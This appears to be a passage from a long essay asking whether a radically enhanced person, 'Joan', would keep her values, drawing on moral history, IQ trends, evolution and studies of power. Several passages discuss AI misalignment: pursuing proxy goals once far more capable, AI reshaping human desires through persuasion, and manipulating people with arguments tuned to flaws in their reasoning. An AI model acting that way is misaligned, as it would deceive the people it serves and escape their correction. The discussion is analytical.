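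*Cultures and Persons* reports that the political scientist Christian Welzel found that values favouring individual freedom over obedience had risen in almost every country he studied, and fastest in knowledge-based economies. This and Jackson and Medvedev's finding that countries have drawn apart can both be true, since countries moving in the same direction still diverge if some move faster. The findings do conflict on Asia and Africa, where Jackson and Medvedev found these values roughly stable on average. Welzel had to estimate earlier values for countries that hadn't yet joined the survey, which may explain some of the difference.

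Over about forty years, the share of Australians who prized obedience in children fell by half without any cognitive enhancement. If Joan's opinions shift by a similar amount in the decades after her treatment, her friends can't assume that the treatment caused the change. The survey is also a reason to doubt that better-informed people all end up with the same values. Schooling and communications have improved in both Pakistan and Australia, but opinion about obedience moved in opposite directions in the two countries.

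### Why a society's values change

Sometimes people learn something new. Abolitionists printed a plan of the slave ship *Brookes* showing 454 people packed into its hold, and Thomas Clarkson, one of their leaders, said it struck everyone who saw it with horror. But Brown thinks campaigners mostly made people look at something they already knew about, so new information seems to have mattered less than we might expect.

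Changes in circumstances probably mattered more. The American Revolution made slavery a useful subject for politicians. Economic growth also gave influence to people in new industries who had little money invested in slavery and didn't much like the old elite. Welzel's figures suggest that wealth and values affect each other. Countries that grew richer moved further towards valuing freedom, and countries that valued freedom more went on to grow richer.

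Values can also spread through selection among cultures, in which one culture grows, conquers others or attracts imitators while its rivals shrink. After 1815 Britain was the strongest country in the world, and it used diplomacy and its navy to make Portugal, France and the Netherlands give up their slave trades. Brown is surely right that British power explains much of how abolition spread, but he goes too far in saying that no country abolished slavery without Britain's example or pressure. In Haiti, enslaved people freed themselves in a revolution. The spread of abolition also doesn't show that selection favours good values, because British power had earlier helped to spread slavery.

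Joan would meet new information and new circumstances after her treatment. She would understand things that nobody had understood before, and she would no longer need most of what she used to get from other people. Her values might change for these reasons alone, even if the treatment left her feelings as they were. But she would not be subject to the selection that acts on societies, where one with foolish values may lose people to a neighbour with better ones. There is only one Joan, so no other version of her could replace her if her values went wrong.

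### Hanson's fear of cultural drift

The economist Robin Hanson thinks societies are now in a similar position. In *Our Big Oops* he compares a culture to a car on a winding road, which stays on the road if the driver steers well enough for the bends and her speed. A culture stays on the road if cultures vary enough, and selection between them is strong enough, to keep up with changes in their surroundings and random changes in the cultures themselves.

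Hanson argues that these conditions were met three hundred years ago, when there were hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures and life around them changed slowly. If one adopted harmful habits, war, famine or disease soon destroyed it and its neighbours took over the land. Since then, nations have absorbed the peasant cultures, and a single worldwide elite increasingly sets national norms. The world economy now doubles in less than twenty years, and we admire activists who change our norms for reasons that have little to do with survival. Cultures rarely die out. Firms still compete, so technology and business practices keep improving, but nothing weeds out bad norms on matters such as marriage and children.

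Hanson's main evidence is falling birth rates. He expects the world's population and economy to peak and then shrink, innovation to stop, and small religious groups with large families, such as the Amish, to become dominant. Groups like these have been doubling about every twenty years. At that rate, the roughly 400,000 Amish in North America would number 13 billion after fifteen doublings, or 300 years. This assumes that fifteen generations of young Amish will stay Amish and have as many children as their parents did.

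*Considerations on Cultural Drift*, a partly sympathetic reply to Hanson by someone who had interviewed him, considers the forecast about innovation the weakest part of Hanson's argument. The forecast relies on economic models in which fewer people have fewer ideas, and a researcher who developed one of those models says that his results are not a forecast. Robert Boyd, who studies cultural evolution, thinks that science depends less on population size than invention in villages did, because universities and similar institutions have made discovery routine.

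Jackson and Medvedev's results are also a problem for Hanson's argument. If the world were becoming a single culture, national values should have converged, but on questions of personal freedom they have moved apart. Hanson could reply that the survey covers the general population, while he is talking about elites, and that a couple of hundred countries is still very few compared with hundreds of thousands of villages.

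The more basic objection is that a maladaptive norm isn't necessarily harmful. Hanson means a norm that leads a culture to shrink or die out, and a culture can do that while treating people well. A reader of another of his essays, *Abstraction Worsens Drift*, asked whether we'd be better off if our culture had been frozen in 1500. Most people of that time would have been horrified to learn that women would vote and own land. Hanson answers that a culture that dies out can't achieve anything else it cares about. That is true, but it only shows that survival is necessary.

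The steering part of his argument applies best to Joan. Ordinary people's values stay within bounds partly because others copy them, argue with them, or refuse to associate with them. If someone changes faster than others can respond, her values may drift even if each of her decisions seems sensible.

### Did rising IQ scores make people kinder?

Average IQ scores rose for most of the twentieth century, a trend called the Flynn effect after the political scientist James Flynn. It's hard to say whether this was a change in culture or in mental capacity. Better food and fewer childhood diseases may have improved brains, while schooling and office work taught people new ways of thinking. Jakob Pietschnig and Martin Voracek (2015) pooled results from nearly four million people in 31 countries and found a gain of about 2.8 points per decade. At that rate, someone with an average score in 1910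 would have scored about 72 by the standards of 2010. A score that low now suggests difficulty with everyday life, yet the people of 1910 ran railways and wrote novels, so the tests can't have been measuring the same thing in both years.

In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker suggested that the rise in IQ scores had also improved people's morals. The largest gains were on questions that require abstract thinking, such as what two different things have in common. People who are used to setting their own experience aside and reasoning about imaginary cases should also find it easier to imagine being in another person's place. Flynn told a story that fits this. He asked his father, who was prejudiced against black people, how he would feel if he woke up with black skin. His father said it was a stupid question, because nobody's skin had ever changed colour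 overnight.

The evidence that people's general intelligence rose is weak. Between 1947 and 2002, American children gained about 24 points on the part of one test that asks how two things are alike, but only about four points on vocabulary and two on arithmetic. Jelte Wicherts and colleagues (2004) compared generations in five sets of test results and found that people with the same underlying ability scored differently on some parts of a test depending on their generation. We wouldn't expect this if people had simply become more intelligent. Jan te Nijenhuis and Henk van der Flier (2013) found that gains tended to be somewhat smaller on the tests that depend most on general intelligence.

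Scores have also fallen in some countries. Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg (2018) found both the rise and the fall among brothers in Norway. Because brothers have the same parents, changes in which families have children cannot be the main cause.

Pinker could still be right about morals, since a habit of abstract thinking might make people fairer even if it isn't general intelligence. But the timing doesn't fit very well. Violent crime in the United States rose steeply between the early 1960s and the early 1990s, while IQ scores were still going up. Britain abolished slavery long before anyone took an IQ test, so rising scores are at most one cause of moral change among many. If people did become kinder by learning to take hypothetical questions seriously, that is a cultural change, and Joan could learn the same habit from a good teacher.

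### What bigger brains did to our ancestors' aims

The evolution of the human brain is the only large change in mental capacity on record. Some people who worry about AI use it to argue that values don't survive a big rise in intelligence. Evolution favours genes that spread, so we can loosely call reproduction its goal. Animals pursue that goal through substitutes. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) calls these "vicarious selectors", inner preferences that reject a bad choice before it can kill the animal. For example, an animal spits out a bitter berry because of the taste, without knowing about poison.

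Hunger, lust and love of children served our ancestors as substitutes for a desire to reproduce, and for a long time they reliably led to descendants. When people became clever enough to understand reproduction, they could have started to pursue it for its own sake, but mostly they went on wanting food and sex, and invented condoms. Nate Soares takes this as a warning that a machine shaped through rough substitutes for what we want will pursue those substitutes in ways we never intended once it becomes far more capable.

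Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, argues in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* that Soares ignores how successfully humans have reproduced. There are eight billion humans and only a few hundred thousand chimpanzees. If intelligence usually led a species to abandon reproduction, Cannell would expect to find the ruins of other clever species that died out, and there are none. He thinks evolution adjusted our motives together with our abilities. Some people consciously want descendants, as nobles who worried about their bloodlines did, and their genes would become more common if everyone else stopped having children.

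Commenters objected that evolution favours a growing share of the next generation, not large populations as such. If a gene gives its carriers slightly more children but makes everybody in the species slightly less fertile, it will spread even if the species shrinks. Yet people with every opportunity to increase their share often choose not to. Cannell answers that humans aren't a failure on any reasonable measure. The commenters are right about how selection works, but Cannell is right that nothing like the disaster in Soares's analogy has happened yet.

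A thought experiment from the same debate helps to explain why neither side gives way. Suppose a designer made human beings 100,000 years ago, intending them to have plenty of descendants, and came back today. She gave them a taste for sweetness so that they would eat fruit, and curiosity so that they would explore the valley. They have since invented ice cream, and they explore imaginary valleys on a screen. They still avoid pain and love their children. She would certainly be surprised, but whether she should be pleased depends on exactly what she wanted, and that question has no answer because she is imaginary.

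Human brains had hardly changed while she was away, but people had kept having ideas, discarding the bad ones and building on the rest, until they had choices that no one in her time had faced. Larger brains made this possible, but most of the effects came long after brains had grown. This is worrying for Joan's clinic. Her examiners might correctly find after a month that her motives are intact, but ten years later she may have thought of ways to satisfy those motives that would have appalled her before the enhancement. For example, if part of her kindness is a wish to see happy faces, there may be easier ways to produce them than helping people.

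Cannell's more hopeful view is less comforting for one person than for a species. He accepts that the safeguards in our motives fail in many individuals, perhaps most, but says this doesn't matter as long as the species does well. Joan's friends, however, have only one guardian for the children. The safeguards also had a long time to develop. The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of *A Better Ape*, a book on the evolution of morality, describes a theory that language, reasoning and moral reasoning all developed because they helped our ancestors learn and cooperate. If that is correct, cleverness and decency developed together over many thousands of generations, whereas Joan's treatment would raise only her cleverness, and would do so in a year.

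Unlike evolution, Joan can say what she wants from the treatment and stop it if it goes wrong. Comparing her with our ancestors may be more useful. A mother a million years ago had no interest in spreading her genes. As far as we can tell from other apes, she cared about her children, her food and her place in the group, and her descendants, with much larger brains, still do. Heath, in *Harari vs. Henrich*, argues that the human line is too young to have evolved several new mental abilities from nothing, so they probably came from a fairly small change to something primates already had. If so, a big gain in ability can leave older motives largely in place.

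The record is worse for those who didn't change. Every other species of great ape is now endangered, mostly because humans wanted their land or their meat. But unlike Joan, who cares about her friends, our ancestors never cared about chimpanzees in the first place.

### How the two kinds of change differ

| | Cultural change | Capacity change |
|---|---|---|
| How long it takes | Usually decades | About a year for Joan, millions of years for our ancestors |
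| Whether people can undo it | Usually, for better or worse | Easily with a drug or a switch, but perhaps never with new tissue |
| Whether others change too | Mostly yes | Not if only Joan has the treatment |
| Whether institutions can correct errors | Often, though slowly | Only while other people can judge what she does |
| What happens to the sources of motivation | The same feelings attach to different things | The feelings themselves may change |

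*The cultural evolution of technology* notes that culture produces well-adapted tools much faster than genes produce well-adapted bodies. But when a society's values change, much of the change happens because old people die and young people replace them, so few individuals have to change very much, whereas Joan would have to go through all of the change herself.

Societies can undo good changes as well as bad ones. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, and Napoleon restored it in 1802. But people who regret a cultural change can at least campaign against it with the same brains they had before it. If Joan's treatment made her indifferent to her friends, she might be able to reverse it but see no reason to.

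When Newton turned against the slave trade, so did thousands of others, and they could compare their reasons. Even people who disagreed could understand those reasons. Anderson (2014) argues in *The Quest for Free Labor* that societies correct their moral mistakes through "experiments in living", and that this works better when everyone affected can help design and interpret the experiment. After abolition, former owners and freed people disagreed about what free labour should mean, and the freed people's objections changed the answer. Joan's friends can also raise objections, but she may be able to answer them all whether or not she's right.

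The difference in motivation probably matters most. Abolitionists showed people who already felt pity for their neighbours that they had reason to feel it for strangers in the hold of a ship. This only works on someone who can feel pity, so it presumably wouldn't have worked on the two patients whose childhood brain injuries left them without guilt. History is therefore a fair guide to what might happen if Joan's treatment leaves her feelings alone, and it suggests that her values could still change a great deal. We can learn very little from it about what she'd be like if her feelings changed as well.

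### When people can edit what they want

The two kinds of change would merge if people could alter their own desires, because their culture would lead them to choose changes to their brains. People can already do this in small ways. For example, someone who dislikes being hungry all the time can take semaglutide, a drug that reduces appetite. Better drugs, implants or gene editing might do the same for jealousy, ambition or love.

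Some early changes to the mind might be popular. If researchers found the genetic variants that make psychopathy more likely, most parents would probably agree to have them removed from their children. People might also accept a weakening of our ability to think of an enemy as less than human, so that we could do it only to people who had done it first. In peacetime, hardly anyone would defend this ability as it is. But each change would also alter the people who decide on the next one. After a few generations, people might want things that nobody alive today would recognise as good, even though a majority had approved every step.

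Powerful AI could strengthen this loop. People who work on AI safety often hope to build machines that do whatever humans want, but a machine that is good at persuasion or at designing drugs can change what humans want. It would be like a self-driving car that steers by a weathervane on its own bonnet, which turns as the car moves.

Slowing the change only delays the problem, because small random shifts add up over generations just as they would over the steps of Joan's treatment. The drift can level off if something pulls values back towards the starting point. For example, if each generation's values move a tenth of the way back and then shift one unit in a random direction, their typical distance from the starting point levels off at about 2.3 units, however long the process continues.

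For Joan, the pull could come from a written record of what she cared about before the treatment, which she had agreed to consult before each adjustment. For a society, it could come from a rule that keeps people close to the human nature they evolved with. Either would also hold back changes for the better, and somebody has to choose the starting point. In Australia's first World Values Survey, 39% of people named obedience as an important quality in a child. If those parents could have made their children obedient by nature, many might have done so, and the later fall to 18% might never have happened.

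## What power over others does to people

Parents who could make their children obedient by nature would have extraordinary power over them. Joan might have similar power over her friends without altering their brains, because she could predict what they would do and know what to say to change their minds. She could keep all her values and still become dangerous if this power changed how she acted on them. The closest evidence comes from unenhanced people who gained power over others.

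### Leaders who divide money

In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015) gave Swiss business students power over small sums of money. In the first experiment, they picked 162 of 478 students at random to be leaders. Each leader made one anonymous choice that set the pay of everyone in their group, and the followers had no say. By default, the leader got 220 points and each follower got 190. The leader could give up 10 points to give each follower 20 more, or gain 50 points by taking 60 from each follower. Some leaders had three followers instead of one, and some had an extra option that gained them 150 points and cost their followers 180.

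An estimated 39% of leaders with one follower and no extra option took points from the follower. The figure was 61% for leaders with three followers, 59% for those with the extra option, and 78% for those with both.

The second experiment had 168 leaders, who each made choices over fifteen rounds and earned $59 on average. Before it began, only about 3% of the students said a responsible leader should take from followers, and the leaders knew this when they started. Each leader began with one follower. After five rounds, 72 leaders chosen at random got two more followers, and after ten rounds they also got the option of taking much more. Among these leaders, the estimated chance of taking from followers in every round rose from 20% in the first five rounds to 25% in the next five and 39% in the last five. Among the other leaders, it stayed between 13% and 15%.

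Many leaders also went against what they had said. Among those who hadn't endorsed taking from followers, 81% of leaders with extra power took from them at least once in the last ten rounds, compared with 53% of those without it.

The leaders who got more power were chosen at random, so the extra power must have caused the extra taking. But the extra power also changed the deal they were offered, so we can't tell whether it changed the leaders themselves.

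| What the leader had | Most the leader could gain over the default | What each follower would lose |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 50 | 60 |
| Three followers | 50 | 20 |
| Three followers and the extra option | 150 | 60 |

With three followers, a leader could gain the same 50 points as with one, while each follower lost a third as much. The extra option then tripled the gain, and each follower lost as much as the single follower had lost at the start. The followers' total loss was always six points for every five the leader gained, so only a leader who thought in totals would have considered the trade equally harmful at every stage. A leader who disliked hurting any one person badly might take more at both stages without any change in her feelings.

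Bendahan and colleagues explain the result with a formula for how satisfied a leader is:

satisfaction = L + lx − c(p) × max(x − n, 0)

In this model, a leader adds to her starting pay with each unit she takes, but she feels discomfort at each unit beyond the most that other people would accept. She goes past that limit only if her gain from each unit is greater than her discomfort. The model rests on the assumption that her discomfort falls as her power rises. The results fit this assumption, but they would also fit a discomfort that depends on how badly each victim does, not on her power.

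The result on honesty matters most for Joan's friends. Students who scored higher on an honesty questionnaire took less at the start, but their honesty showed no sign of protecting them from the effect of gaining power. Joan's long record of telling the truth comes entirely from a time when she had little power.

Testosterone seemed to matter more. Extra power increased how much leaders took, and the increase was more than twice as large among those with high testosterone as among those with low testosterone. Mead (2018) built on this result and found that power made people with high testosterone feel more entitled to exploit others. Both findings rest on the combined effect of power and testosterone in fairly small samples, and such results often fail to replicate. The main result is more reliable because it appeared in two experiments, but both used young business students at one kind of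 university.

### Other people's points of view

Adam Galinsky and colleagues (2006), in *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, reported that power makes people worse at seeing things as others do. In their best-known experiment, volunteers drew a capital E on their own foreheads. An E that reads correctly to the person drawing it looks backwards to anyone facing them. About a third of the volunteers led to feel powerful drew it this way, compared with about an eighth of those led to feel powerless.

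In two further experiments, volunteers who felt powerful were more likely to forget that other people didn't know what they knew. For example, someone who knows that a dinner was awful can tell that "it was marvellous" is sarcastic, but might forget that a colleague who wasn't there can't tell.

Accounts differ on how the volunteers came to feel powerful. According to Kellogg Insight's *Losing Touch*, half of them recalled a time when they had a lot of power and the other half a time when they had little. According to Galinsky's later account, in Columbia Business School's *bad bosses forget one simple thing*, half controlled a resource their partners depended on. The difference matters because having power is much closer to Joan's situation than remembering it is.

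The finding also failed to replicate in the one attempt listed in FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, an entry in a catalogue of replications. That attempt was part of Many Labs 3, in which Charles Ebersole and colleagues (2016) repeated a set of well-known experiments with about 2,700 students and 700 people online.

Even if the effect is real, it may be caused by powerlessness rather than power. In *Low power individuals in social power research*, Schaerer, du Plessis and colleagues reviewed experiments on power and found that many had no neutral comparison group. People who have just recalled a time when someone had power over them may become unusually attentive to others, which would make the powerful group look self-centred even if it was behaving normally.

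So Joan's friends shouldn't assume that power would stop her understanding them, and her treatment might well make her better at it. But they might still have another problem. Galinsky describes how bosses think they are whispering when their workers hear them shouting. If Joan casually mentions that she'd sell the house, her friend may take it as an instruction.

### Diplomats, lottery winners and dictators

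Until 2002, diplomats at the United Nations in New York could ignore parking tickets because the police had no way to make them pay. Raymond Fisman and Edward Miguel (2007) counted more than 150,000 unpaid tickets over five years. Kuwait's diplomats averaged nearly 250 each, while Norway's and Sweden's had none. Diplomats from more corrupt countries generally had more unpaid tickets. When the city gained the right to confiscate their number plates, unpaid tickets fell by almost 98%.

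So the same freedom affected people very differently, and a modest penalty stopped nearly all the abuse. But parking is a small matter, and these people's governments could recall them.

Lotteries hand out money at random, which gives people some independence from others, if not much power over them. Daniel Doherty, Alan Gerber and Donald Green (2006) surveyed 342 American lottery winners and found that bigger winners were more hostile to inheritance taxes. Their broader views about inequality and the role of government differed much less. Nattavudh Powdthavee and Andrew Oswald followed British people before and after they won, and found that winners moved somewhat to the political right. Money apparently shifts people's opinions, mostly in ways that suit them, but it didn't transform these people's characters.

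Rulers are a better comparison for someone with great power. Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken (2005) studied 57 national leaders who died in office from illness or accident, since the timing of such deaths is more or less random. Economic growth often changed noticeably, for better or worse, after an autocrat died, but they found no such effect after the death of a democratic leader. When a ruler faces few checks, a country's fortunes depend heavily on what that ruler is like.

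The political scientist Milan Svolik explains in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012) how a ruler can escape the checks on him. A dictator usually starts out depending on allies who could overthrow him. About two-thirds of the dictators forced out unconstitutionally between 1946 and 2008 fell to people inside their own governments. But removing a dictator is dangerous, so his allies tolerate power grabs that seem too small to justify the risk of trying. After enough of these, they can no longer remove him. When Lenin died in 1924, Stalin was one of several leading figures in the Soviet Politburo. Six other men were full members that summer. By the end of 1940, four of them had been shot, one had killed himself, and an assassin had killed Trotsky in Mexico.

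### Whether power changes people or reveals them

When people behave badly in power, power may have changed them. They may also have had the same motives all along but lacked the opportunity to act on them. Or the people who want power, and are good at getting it, may be worse than average to begin with.

Selection can't explain the results of the Swiss experiments, because leaders were chosen at random. Outside such experiments, selection can favor honest or dishonest people, depending on the country. Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang (2017) found that students in India who cheated in a dice game were more likely to want government jobs. In Denmark, Sebastian Barfort and colleagues (2019) found that the more honest students preferred public service. The clinic's volunteers could similarly be better or worse than average, depending on what people expect an enhanced person could get away with.

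There is fairly strong evidence that power reveals the character people already have. The diplomats behaved very differently from one another while nobody could punish them, and their behavior improved almost at once when somebody could. If immunity had damaged their characters, we would expect them to improve more slowly. Bendahan and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which power made people more selfish mainly when being moral wasn't an important part of how they saw themselves. Their own result on honesty conflicts with this, so we can't expect a questionnaire to predict well how power will affect someone.

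The evidence that power permanently changes people's motives is weaker. The best test would be to give leaders more power, then take it away and see whether their original behavior returned. The Swiss experiment increased leaders' power but never reduced it. The lottery studies suggest that people's opinions do change. Decades of ruling among flatterers may change a person much more, but it's hard to separate that effect from what the ruler was like beforehand.

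Power seems mostly to remove people's reasons for behaving well, and what they do then depends on who they are. This helps Joan's friends because it means checks can work on someone whose motives they can't inspect.

### Morality outside its usual range

Wei Dai thinks human morality could fail in a way that none of these cases would show, and he compares it to machine learning. A program trained to recognise animals in photographs usually does well on similar photographs but may give absurd answers on very different ones. People can also search for small changes to a picture that make the program confidently wrong. Dai argues that human values probably have both weaknesses. They developed among people of roughly equal power who faced a limited range of choices, and outside that range they may produce judgments that are close to random.

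Suppose Joan discovers that a game on her computer has accidentally produced creatures that seem conscious. May she switch it off? Would saving the game first make that acceptable, even if she never meant to restart it? If there are two identical copies, may she delete one? Her feelings about people and animals didn't develop to deal with these questions, and if she always refuses to switch anything off, she may waste resources that could do more good elsewhere. A radically enhanced person could face questions like these every week and have the power to act on her answers.

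Someone with great skill at persuasion could exploit the other weakness. If Joan wants to convince her friends of something, she can try out arguments in her head until she finds one that she predicts will work. Even if she sincerely wants to help them, she may find an argument that works because of a flaw in their reasoning. This is harder to defend against than to do, because she can easily check whether her friends now agree with her, but they have no simple way to tell a manipulative argument from a good one. They could refuse to listen to her at all, but then they couldn't learn from her.

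One reply is that our instincts are a safeguard. If someone's theory of society implies that a whole class of people must die, horror should stop them from acting on it. Dai doubts that instinct is reliable in new kinds of situations, though he came to accept that instinct and deliberate reasoning can each catch some of the other's mistakes. Another reply is that explicit reasoning has already made our lives very different from our ancestors' lives, and people have learned to judge questions about vaccines, copyright and organ donation reasonably well. But they had a long time to argue about these questions, and nobody could impose an answer on everyone else in the meantime.

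The argument is plausible, but the experiments barely test it, because dividing money among three students is well within the usual human range. Dai himself has asked for empirical research on how serious these "human safety problems" are.

### Who should go first

If we can't be sure what power will do to an enhanced person, we might try to choose that person well, surround her with equals, or enhance everybody. Any of these could fail if a small group gets the treatment first and doesn't want to share it.

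Choosing people of proven character helps if the assessment is any good. Suppose, with invented figures, that one in ten volunteers would abuse great power, and that the clinic rejects 90% of them, along with 20% of the others. A group of ten who pass has about a 13% chance of including at least one abuser, compared with 65% for ten unselected volunteers. If the clinic rejects only half of the abusers, the chance is about 49%. The Swiss result on honesty suggests that this second case is more realistic, because the clinic would have to judge volunteers by how they behaved when they had little power.

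The approach also depends on someone controlling who gets the treatment. tsvibt thinks such control is largely infeasible and likely to cause justified conflict. Companies already sell embryo screening to ordinary parents, and it would be hard to tell those parents that only the virtuous may use a better version. He also suspects that people who use enhancement early, despite good reasons for caution, may be unusually reckless or overconfident. A small group that used it first without asking permission would not have taken the character test.

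Enhanced people could monitor one another in ways the rest of us couldn't. Suppose each member of a group of ten has a 10% chance of going wrong. If those chances are independent, a majority will go wrong in about one case in 6,800. If they all depend on a single flaw in the treatment that would corrupt everyone together, a majority will go wrong in one case in ten. tsvibt fears that members of an early group would become more alike by spending time together, and so would make the same mistakes and notice fewer of each other's. Copies of one emulated mind would be an extreme case of this similarity.

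The members may also check one another without protecting anyone else. Ancient Sparta had two kings, and elected officials who could put either of them on trial. According to Plutarch, those officials declared war every year on the helots, the people who farmed the Spartans' land, so that Spartans could kill them without guilt. And if one member gets a further upgrade before the rest, the others will have to choose, as Stalin's colleagues did, between starting a dangerous fight over a small advantage and letting it pass.

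tsvibt favours giving everyone access. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, he argues that societies mostly control dangerous people through strong moral majorities. If only a few people have a powerful technology, those who want to break the rules may get hold of it, or those who have it may begin to break them. If everyone has it, the majority gains as much as the rule-breakers do. This is the best of the three answers for someone who wants Joan to have equals who can refuse her, but it does little about weapons that let one person kill millions, which is why the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu want moral enhancement as well.

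Wide access also has to arrive in time. If the method is embryo selection, the first enhanced people will be babies, and the rest of the world will have about twenty years to copy the method before those children can do much with their abilities. If the method works on adults within a year, the first group could be far ahead before anyone else starts. Each of the three answers therefore works better when the first group's lead is small and others can catch up quickly. If that can't be arranged, safety depends almost entirely on Joan's character, which, as we've seen, is hard to test.

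### Whether cleverer people would make the world safer

*HIA and X-risk part 1* also claims more generally that human intelligence amplification (HIA) would lower existential risk, the danger that humanity dies out or permanently ruins its future. tsvibt is mainly concerned with the risk from AI. He assumes that AI as capable as humans would kill everyone unless people first solve the very difficult problem of giving it acceptable goals.

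Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed the reversal test in 2006 to identify people who prefer things as they are for no good reason. If someone says that raising human intelligence would be dangerous, we ask whether lowering it would make us safer. If they say it wouldn't, they are claiming that our present intelligence is about the best possible, and they should explain why.

One decent answer is that a less intelligent humanity might be safer, since it might never have built nuclear weapons, though it would also cope worse with a pandemic. Another, which tsvibt raises against his own position in a companion essay of January 2026, is that our laws and institutions have adapted to people of about our present ability. A sudden change in either direction could disrupt them, even if a higher level would be better once everyone had adjusted. This second answer seems right, and it is more a reason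 to enhance people slowly than to avoid enhancing them at all.

He also argues that doing good takes more ideas than doing harm. Anyone with a knife can cut a person open, but a surgeon has to know where to cut, what to do next and how to look after the patient. Making a pile of nuclear material melt down is much easier than getting useful power from it. We also may have only one chance to get some things right, so we have to think well beforehand instead of learning by trial and error. More brainpower should therefore help those who want to do good more than those who only want to do something big.

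But if bad outcomes need fewer ideas than good ones, we may reach them first. Suppose that at the present rate it would take 20 years to build dangerous AI and 60 years to learn how to make it safe. If enhancement doubles both rates, the times fall to 10 and 30 years, and dangerous AI still comes first. But the gap shrinks from 40 years to 20, which would help greatly if a ban on dangerous AI could last 25 years but not 45. This may be why Yudkowsky's version of the plan, as tsvibt describes it, begins by delaying AI.

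The companion essay, *HIA and X-risk part 2: Why it hurts*, gives reasons to think enhancement would speed up AI research more than safety work or regulation. Some AI research depends mostly on hard ideas and needs little equipment, so clever people would speed it up a lot and governments would struggle to detect it. Safety work may depend more on patience and on noticing flaws in your own thinking. Regulation depends on explaining the danger to politicians, most of whom wouldn't be enhanced, and giving them time to negotiate. tsvibt collected these objections to try to change his own mind, and he doesn't believe all of them.

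He replies to many of them in advance. He argues that if society draws its cleverest people into dangerous work, fixing society is itself a hard problem that needs more brainpower. He also expects abler AI researchers to see the danger more clearly, since most of them don't want to die. The second reply is doubtful, because Stanovich and West found that abler people favour their own side as much as anyone else does. Similarly, a reader of the companion essay pointed out that millions of people already have IQs above 145, and almost none of them are trying to reduce the danger from AI. That is weak evidence, since few people of any ability are doing so, but it suggests that raising intelligence alone won't make people work on the right problem.

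tsvibt compares this to giving a three-year-old the strength of an adult. If the child also gets an adult's self-control, nobody need come to much harm, but without it the result would be a disaster. Joan at least starts with an adult's self-control, though she developed it as a nurse whose mistakes other people could usually put right.

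## Whether moral enhancement could make cognitive enhancement safer

Joan's friends would have less to fear if the clinic could improve her character along with her intellect. Moral enhancement is an intervention meant to improve a person's moral motives or judgement. In *Moral Enhancement*, the philosopher Thomas Douglas focuses on changes that leave someone with morally better motives, which isn't the same as making her behave better. A person may behave well only because others could punish her, and they may be unable to punish Joan once her intellect is enhanced.

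### Persson and Savulescu's argument

Persson and Savulescu argued in *The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement* (2008), and at greater length in *Unfit for the Future* (2012), that greater intelligence is dangerous without better morals. It is easier to do great harm than equally great good. Science gives more and more people the means to do great harm, and cognitive enhancement would speed science up. Among billions of people, a few will want to use those means. Until someone can improve people's morals enough to prevent this, cognitive enhancement makes the world more dangerous in at least one respect.

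The philosopher John Harris disputed the claim about harm, but Persson and Savulescu have the stronger argument. Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, gives the example of Jasper Schuringa, who jumped on a man trying to set off a bomb on a plane in 2009 and probably saved all 290 people on board. Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, answer that Schuringa could save them only because someone else was trying to kill them. Most drivers could kill several people today by steering into a crowd, but few will ever have the chance to save as many. Eradicating smallpox took ten years and a programme covering every country, while a group with the virus could start a global epidemic much faster by releasing it in every major airport. Harris adds that if a madman is about to destroy the world, anyone who kills him saves it just as quickly. But another madman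 could try later, and if he succeeds the damage is permanent.

The argument holds even if very few people are bad. Suppose a million people could each build a weapon that kills everyone, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of using it in a given year. The chance that somebody uses one that year is about 63%. A treatment that halved everybody's chance would lower this only to 39%, and lowering it to 1% would require cutting everybody's chance a hundredfold. Making the average person a bit kinder therefore wouldn't help much. The treatment would have to work on the worst people, who are unlikely to volunteer. Persson and Savulescu think that a safe and effective treatment should be compulsory.

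Persson and Savulescu also think that morals have improved very little since Confucius, the Buddha and Socrates, compared with technology. But they quote Pinker's estimate that the wars of the twentieth century would have killed two billion people, instead of 100 million, if they had killed the same share of the population as wars in a typical tribal society. If that is even roughly right, the share of people killed in war fell twentyfold without moral enhancement drugs. They point out, however, that one outbreak of violence can now do far more damage. More intelligent people seem to be slightly more decent on average, but the link is too weak to rely on.

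None of this is a case against cognitive enhancement. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, argue that putting moral enhancement first would threaten the development of moral enhancement itself, because developing it will take a lot of difficult science. Persson and Savulescu reply to a similar complaint from Harris by asking why we can't pursue both together.

The argument fits Joan even better than it fits humanity, because she could probably find the means of doing harm on her own, without waiting for scientists to discover them.

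### Whether better reasoning is enough

Harris thinks the best moral enhancement is a better understanding of the world. Douglas had suggested weakening emotions that interfere with morality, such as a strong aversion to certain racial groups. Harris replies that racism, unlike a fear of spiders, usually involves false beliefs, which evidence and argument can correct. He credits education, law and public disapproval with greatly reducing racism over the last hundred years. He also doubts that a drug could remove only the bad aversions, since we'd want to keep our horror of anyone who tortures people we love.

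Persson and Savulescu accept that arguments work against racism, but they point out that people often know what is right and don't do it. Someone who sincerely believes that she should give more to the poor may still spend the money on herself. Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, also concede that sympathy is often misdirected, because we feel it most for the suffering in front of us. They conclude that people need both sound judgement and enough motivation to act on it. This seems right. After his operation, EVR was good at solving imaginary moral problems, so improving his reasoning would hardly have helped his family.

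Harris's other objection is that moral enhancement threatens freedom. Borrowing a phrase from Milton's *Paradise Lost*, he says that people must be "free to fall", because there is no virtue in doing what you can't avoid. Persson and Savulescu answer that moral enhancement doesn't reduce freedom on either of the usual views of free will. On one view, we are free even though earlier causes determine all our choices. A treatment then just adds another cause, and the enhanced person is as free as someone born kind. On the other view, earlier causes don't determine our choices, so the treatment can only make her more inclined to do right, and she can still do wrong.

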